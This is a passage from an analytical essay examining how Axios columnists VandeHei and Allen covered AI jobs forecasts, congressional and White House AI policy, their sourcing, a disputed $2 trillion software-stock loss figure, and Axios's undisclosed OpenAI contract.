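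Sacks had said much the same before. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, from May 2026, quotes him on a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation. VandeHei and Allen gave some evidence against this in "The AI twilight zone", where they wrote that many people, including Amodei, had given them similar warnings for years. It is therefore unlikely anyone invented the fear for the 2026 election, though campaigners could still have organised the publicity around Coxon. Sacks also had a political interest. Basu reports that he had blessed a midterm operation of more than $100 million, intended partly to punish candidates who favoured tougher rules.

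### Congress

In the 2025 columns, Congress is a bystander. VandeHei and Allen (2025), in *An AI Marshall Plan*, write that it "shrugs" at AI, and that Washington has no appetite for regulation, mainly out of fear that China would win. The title refers to the American programme that helped to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. They make four proposals:

1. An American-led alliance of countries that would follow America's AI rules and strengthen its supplies of materials such as rare earth minerals.
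2. A domestic programme to build AI infrastructure and prepare workers, with the federal government, states and schools acting together.
3. A "congressional kill switch".
4. A push by chief executives to train their staff in AI and find new lines of business that would create jobs.

VandeHei and Allen say that none of these requires regulation. But other countries can't follow America's AI rules unless America has some.

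The "kill switch" VandeHei and Allen propose is a monitoring committee with members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the one that monitored nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1970s. Members with top-secret clearance would examine models before release, prepare Congress and the public for effects on jobs, and educate their colleagues. They would also give extra scrutiny to models that might operate outside human control, which VandeHei and Allen call a "break-in-case-of-emergency lever". But the committee would have no power to delay a release or shut down a model. In "What if they're right?", published the same month, a kill switch meant something that could stop a dangerous AI. The committee would also need companies to hand over their models before release, either voluntarily or because Congress compelled them to through regulation.

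VandeHei and Allen also write that Trump opposes rules that would put America's lead at risk, and that "Congress agrees." They had some grounds for this. In May 2025 the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state ones. In an interview in the same issue of Axios AM, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called for a "light touch" and expected some version of the ban to survive.

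Six days later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the ban from Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz's version would have made states choose between enforcing AI laws and receiving federal broadband money. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) lists Sacks, Microsoft and Meta among the ban's supporters.

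The margin exaggerates how strongly senators disagreed with Trump. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) explains that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed a weaker version with Cruz and then abandoned it, after which even Cruz suggested adopting her amendment to remove the ban. Some Republicans objected mainly to the threat to broadband grants, and a senator who wants states to be free to regulate AI may not want Congress to do it. Still, "Congress agrees" was a poor guide to how the Senate would vote. In their December column, VandeHei and Allen reported that Congress had rejected preemption twice, most recently in the annual defence bill, and that the White House was turning to executive action.

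After Coxon's resignation, VandeHei and Allen stopped describing Congress as indifferent. "The AI twilight zone" quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accusing AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators. Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, a year after trying to stop states from writing their own. VandeHei and Allen call the alarm bipartisan, although Cruz is the only Republican they quote.

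Alarm about AI has led to little legislation. On 2 December 2026, VandeHei and Allen noted that an earlier round of appeals by AI companies for regulation had produced no new laws. The most important federal measures of 2026 came from the president and the Commerce Department.

### "No required oversight"

In their 4 September 2026 column, "AI creators race to understand their creations", VandeHei and Allen write that companies are racing toward superintelligence with "no required oversight" from a federal agency, the Defense Department or outside experts. Later in the column, they mention "very light federal regulation".

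The White House had begun to change its mind that spring, when Mythos alarmed officials. By May it was considering an order to vet all new models before release, Axios reported, and the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test theirs. Officials still saw beating China as an existential priority, so the change in policy counts against fear of China as the explanation.

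Trump signed the scaled-back order on 2 June. At the start of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under the order's terms, which the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop classified tests of how capable models are at cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing. The White House even denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying this would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive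 Order on AI Innovation and Security*. VandeHei and Allen would be right if the order were the whole of federal policy.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes the result as licensing in practice.

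VandeHei and Allen's phrase is defensible if it means that no federal rule required every lab to submit its models for inspection. But a reader would hardly guess from it that the government had taken a company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. They knew about the government's new role, since their 9 July column named its controls as one of three trends. Outsiders still could not tell how voluntary the testing was, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

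## How do private sources and a short format shape the message?

Much of what VandeHei and Allen report about AI comes from private conversations with people who build or buy it. This lets them report things that companies would not put in a press release. But readers usually have to take the columnists' word for what the sources said, and a short column leaves little room to test the sources' claims.

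### One named executive and many unnamed ones

In the May 2025 jobs column, VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei "agreed to go on the record" with a concern that other leading AI executives had told them privately. They say the other executives feared short-term pain and a possible "job bloodbath" while Trump is president, but the forecast of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment is Amodei's alone. Readers who see these claims together could easily conclude that the whole industry privately accepts his numbers.

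VandeHei and Allen also cite "scores of CEOs" who were trying to work out when AI could replace workers. They predict that companies will switch to machines "the second" the technology is good enough, but that may not be what the CEOs told them. Because they name none of the CEOs, readers can't ask them whether they had decided to cut jobs or were only looking into it.

Executives have a reason to want anonymity, because few would want to tell their staff that they are looking for ways to replace them. If they turn out to be wrong, anonymity also spares them from having to admit it publicly, as Axios reported Altman did after his mistake about entry-level jobs.

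The CEOs are not independent witnesses either. Two days after the column, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) pointed out that AI leaders kept calling human-level performance imminent and that "CEOs are listening". If CEOs were preparing for job cuts because Amodei and his competitors had told them to, their preparations are poor evidence that AI could do the work. That piece was more sceptical than the column. It warned that companies that bet wrongly would have disrupted their workforces for nothing, and said some were already backtracking.

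### "Anthropic's warning to the world"

VandeHei and Allen received Amodei's 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", before he published it on 26 January 2026. Early access is common in journalism and gives reporters time to read properly. It also let Amodei choose who would write one of the first accounts of his essay, at a time when few outside experts are likely to have read it. Their column, "Anthropic's warning to the world", quotes only Amodei.

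Most of the column is extracts under labels such as "Massive job loss" and "Rising terror threat". VandeHei and Allen keep some of Amodei's qualifications, including that continued progress "is not certain" and that he would bet against biological attacks starting as soon as they become possible. They also include his warning that AI companies are a danger because they could "brainwash" their users. But the sentences they add are admiring, calling Amodei the architect of "the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and saying, under "Why it matters", that Anthropic's new products are "the talk of Silicon Valley".

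VandeHei and Allen don't mention that the jobs forecast had changed since May 2025, which an outside economist might have noticed. The earlier forecast was that AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. In the essay, Amodei writes that it "will disrupt 50%" of them, again over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but a disrupted job may still exist, and the five years now end eight months later.

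The columns also leave out remedies. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei wants AI companies to steer business customers towards doing more with the same number of people, which he thinks "may buy us some time". He also wants employers to find new work for people whose jobs AI disrupts. The column's "Call to action" is only that wealthy individuals have an obligation to help.

### Who gets quoted

The table counts everyone VandeHei and Allen quote by name in this column and three from 2025: the jobs column, "What if they're right?" and "Trump bets party, presidency on AI". It also counts Musk, whose numerical estimate of the risk they cite.

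| Type of voice | Jobs, May 2025 | p(doom), June 2025 | Trump, December 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or other technology executive | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Politician or political operative | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Independent researcher | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Economist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affected worker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amodei is counted three times among the ten executives. Some of the classifications are debatable. The one researcher is the podcaster Lex Fridman. Kevin Hassett is an economist, but in the December column he speaks as director of Trump's National Economic Council. The jobs column also quotes Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's "chief economic opportunity officer", who is an executive despite the title.

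In the jobs column, the section called "The other side" presents the view of Altman, who also runs an AI company. His line about how a lamplighter would see today's prosperity comes from an essay he published the previous September, so he was not answering Amodei's forecast.

The absence of specialists matters because an executive's account of a product can contain errors that only a specialist would spot. Loewinger gives an example in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*. In 2023, the presenter of the CBS programme "60 Minutes" told viewers that a Google program had taught itself Bengali without training. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, then pointed out that Google's own documents showed Bengali text in the training data.

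Four columns can't show how often VandeHei and Allen quote researchers in general, especially since these four are among their most prominent. They quoted Fei-Fei Li in 2024 and drew on the survey of AI experts in July 2026. The count also treats a single remark the same as a long interview, and it includes no other news organisations for comparison.

### "Six facts. No hyperbole."

"We've been warned", from 29 April 2026, relies more on public evidence. VandeHei and Allen open with "Six facts. No hyperbole. All in the past 60 days." Each fact combines an event with an interpretation of it.

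| The "fact" | The event | The interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the fastest-growing product category ever | Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in April 2026 | One company's growth represents a whole category, and exceeds that of Standard Oil or Google |
| One model is too powerful to release | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to 40 or so organisations | Other companies might not be so careful |
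| AI models are building themselves | Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code | Writing the code amounts to building the model |
| Companies are becoming more secretive | An index of what AI companies disclose fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year | The public knows less about models as they get more powerful |
| Resentment is building fast | Attackers firebombed and shot at Altman's home in the same week | The attacks reflect a wider public mood |
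| AI havoc is no longer theoretical | Software companies lost much of their stock market value | AI agents "erased" $2 trillion |

The interpretation of Mythos holds up well, since the White House was worried enough about the model to consider vetting new releases. The other interpretations need more support. Two attacks show only that a few people are dangerous, and VandeHei and Allen would have done better to cite polls, as they had in December. They also report that OpenAI's target for a fully autonomous AI researcher was 2028, so people were presumably still directing the work when AI was writing the code. On secrecy, they don't say whether the index asked the same questions of the same companies in both years. They open by claiming that the government requires "zero transparency" but later say only that it has no "meaningful requirements" for companies to disclose how they train their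 models.

The column's time frame of "the past 60 days" is also wrong. Cherny made his remark in late January, three months before the column, and VandeHei and Allen themselves say the fall in software shares took ten weeks.

### Did AI agents erase $2 trillion?

The $2 trillion figure was circulating by early February, but sources applied it to different periods. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, quotes JPMorgan analysts saying that software shares had fallen 34 per cent over 12 months, losing about $2 trillion from their peak. Fortune (2026) gives a Goldman Sachs estimate of $2 trillion for a single week. Dow Jones' headline on 27 February, *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks*, used a lower figure.

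Jose (2026), *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, probably describes the same ten weeks as VandeHei and Allen. The S&P 500's software index lost more than 26 per cent between late January and its low in April. If a 34 per cent fall erased $2 trillion, the companies were worth about $5.9 trillion at their peak, and a 26 per cent fall would have erased about $1.5 trillion. So $2 trillion looks too high for ten weeks, unless VandeHei and Allen were counting many companies outside the index.

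VandeHei and Allen have weaker support for their claim that AI agents caused the loss. Investors sold the shares because they feared what AI would do to software companies. The fear had some basis. In February, Axios' chief technology officer expected that the company could soon build a software tool at almost no cost, and Axios (2026) said this showed why software shares had fallen so far. But JPMorgan also blamed investors cutting risk, and on 15 April Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the danger was far more apparent in sentiment than in the companies' financial results. VandeHei and Allen write that investors "realized" which tasks AI would wipe out, which assumes the investors were right.

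Many of them soon changed their minds. Carew (2026) reported in *Software stocks bounce back* that by 3 June a large fund of software shares was down less than 2 per cent for the year, after falling 30 per cent. By 6 October the S&P index was up 5 per cent for the year, and Jose found several analysts who thought the fears had been overstated. VandeHei and Allen could not have known this in April, but they could have quoted people who already doubted the fears. In February, Bove (2026) had reported in *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets* that Goldman Sachs' chief executive, David Solomon, thought the selloff was "too broad". The fears could still prove correct. One strategist told Jose that the real test may come in late 2027, when there will be more computing power for AI coding.

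VandeHei and Allen also say, without giving figures, that the loss was larger relative to the market than those of the dot-com bust or the 2008 financial crisis. JPMorgan had called it the largest fall in over 30 years outside a recession, which excludes both crashes. Baker Boyer's *Software Stocks, AI Disruption, and the Importance of Diversification* lists those crashes as the two largest earlier falls in software shares and notes that both happened in recessions. VandeHei and Allen's claim may be JPMorgan's description with the word "non-recessionary" accidentally left out.

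### "We can't promise you they're wrong"

Before detailing the facts, VandeHei and Allen discuss three widely read forecasts, including *AI 2027* and an imagined economic crisis in 2028. They say these are "probably not" right, then add, "But we can't promise you they're wrong." They say the president and the heads of the AI companies can't either.

This shifts the burden of proof. A person who makes a surprising prediction normally has to give reasons for it, but here the doubters would have to rule it out. Nobody can promise that a prediction about the future is wrong, including the prediction that AI will disappoint. "Probably not" is more informative, though it would help to know whether it means a 40 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance.

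VandeHei and Allen don't say how likely these scenarios are or how much preparing for them would cost. People sensibly prepare for disasters they don't expect, which is why they insure their houses, but they know roughly how likely a fire is and what the insurance costs.

The bulleted list also lets VandeHei and Allen avoid explaining how its six facts are connected, which a paragraph would have forced them to do. They say only that the facts "together" describe a technology that has outrun the public's understanding. The first three facts depend mostly on Anthropic, so they are not three separate signs of what is happening across the industry. Jose reports that software companies' earnings were strong and that partnerships with AI labs helped their shares recover. But a reader of the list might suppose that Anthropic's revenue came at the expense of the software companies in the last item,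 which would make the two items one development.

### The critics and the replies

Some critics thought the columnists had been too trusting. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, that the jobs column repeated a sales pitch useful to employers. Workers who believe that AI is about to replace them have less power to resist layoffs or worse conditions, whether or not AI can do their jobs. Merchant has since interviewed hundreds of workers. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) describes bosses who use the technology as leverage to make jobs less skilled and less secure. Merchant also told an interviewer, in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, that there is "a wide gulf" between what technology CEOs predict and what is happening at work.

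Other critics focused mainly on Amodei. Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs* summarises a CNN writer's complaint that Amodei cited no research for the 50 per cent estimate. VandeHei and Allen cite none either. Romero (2025) replied in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh* that if AI companies expect to do such damage, they have a duty to avoid or compensate for it. VandeHei and Allen's column partly addresses this with Amodei's proposed tax on AI revenue.

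VandeHei and Allen tell readers about their sources' interests. In the jobs column, they call it "an irony" that Amodei described his fears after a day on stage promoting AI that could replace workers, and they report the charge that he was "just hyping it up".

Two statements in September 2026 also supported Allen and VandeHei's reporting of private fears. When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* carried both statements. In a note, Allen and VandeHei called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but they thought members of Congress should know about them.

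These statements make it hard to argue that the columnists exaggerated the private fears or that the companies made them up. They are less useful as an answer to Merchant, because they come from one company and are about human extinction, while Merchant was writing about jobs. An executive can also sincerely believe a warning that happens to suit employers.

Techdirt criticised VandeHei and Allen's political coverage in July 2025 but did not discuss AI. Its main example was a column saying that Trump had "crushed" his first six months. It cited the journalist Judd Legum, who had noticed that they quoted only unnamed Trump aides and advisers. Axios replied that the columns offer "clinical reporting" drawn from conversations with leaders and experts, and "analysis — never opinion". That description is hard to reconcile with the AI columns that recommend policies. Legum's point about sources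 also applies to the January essay column, which quotes only Amodei, but not to the December column on Trump and AI, which gives Bannon plenty of space to attack the policy.

### The OpenAI contract

Axios also has a financial relationship with OpenAI, one of the companies it covers. In January 2025 it announced a three-year deal under which OpenAI would pay for new local newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and ChatGPT could answer questions with summaries of Axios stories and links to them. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI now funds thirteen newsletters and gives Axios staff free credits for its tools, while Axios lets OpenAI train its models on free, published coverage. The companies would not disclose the price, or whether the contract prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

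The Columbia Journalism Review also found that Axios does not mention the deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI, unless the story is about media deals. The AI columns follow the same pattern. "What if they're right?", "We've been warned" and the jobs column all discuss OpenAI and quote Altman without mentioning the deal. The jobs column does include a "Full disclosure", but it is about Axios' hiring policy.

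Lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting a disclosure. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* opens with a one-line note that the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, with a link to a longer statement.

VandeHei was unconcerned when the Columbia Journalism Review asked about conflicts of interest. He said the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. He also said readers can decide whether the coverage is biased, but readers who don't know about the contract can't take it into account.

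There is good evidence that the deal has not bought favourable coverage. Axios has reported on allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides and on OpenAI's court battle with Musk, and local reporters in cities where OpenAI funds newsletters have covered disputes over data centres. The columns rely most on Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main competitor. Disclosure is still necessary because readers can't see which stories Axios chose not to pursue.

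VandeHei is much more open about his enthusiasm for AI. He talks to Claude on long hikes and has said that anyone who thinks AI is overhyped is "on drugs or just not using it correctly". He has called AI a better writer and editor than anyone at Axios, and told his staff they have no choice but to embrace it. He knows the products well, but he is also an employer with a stake in their success, much like the CEOs whose private plans he reports. In February 2026 he promised that Axios would periodically use itself as an example of how AI affects jobs, because he worried that other companies were hiding the effects.
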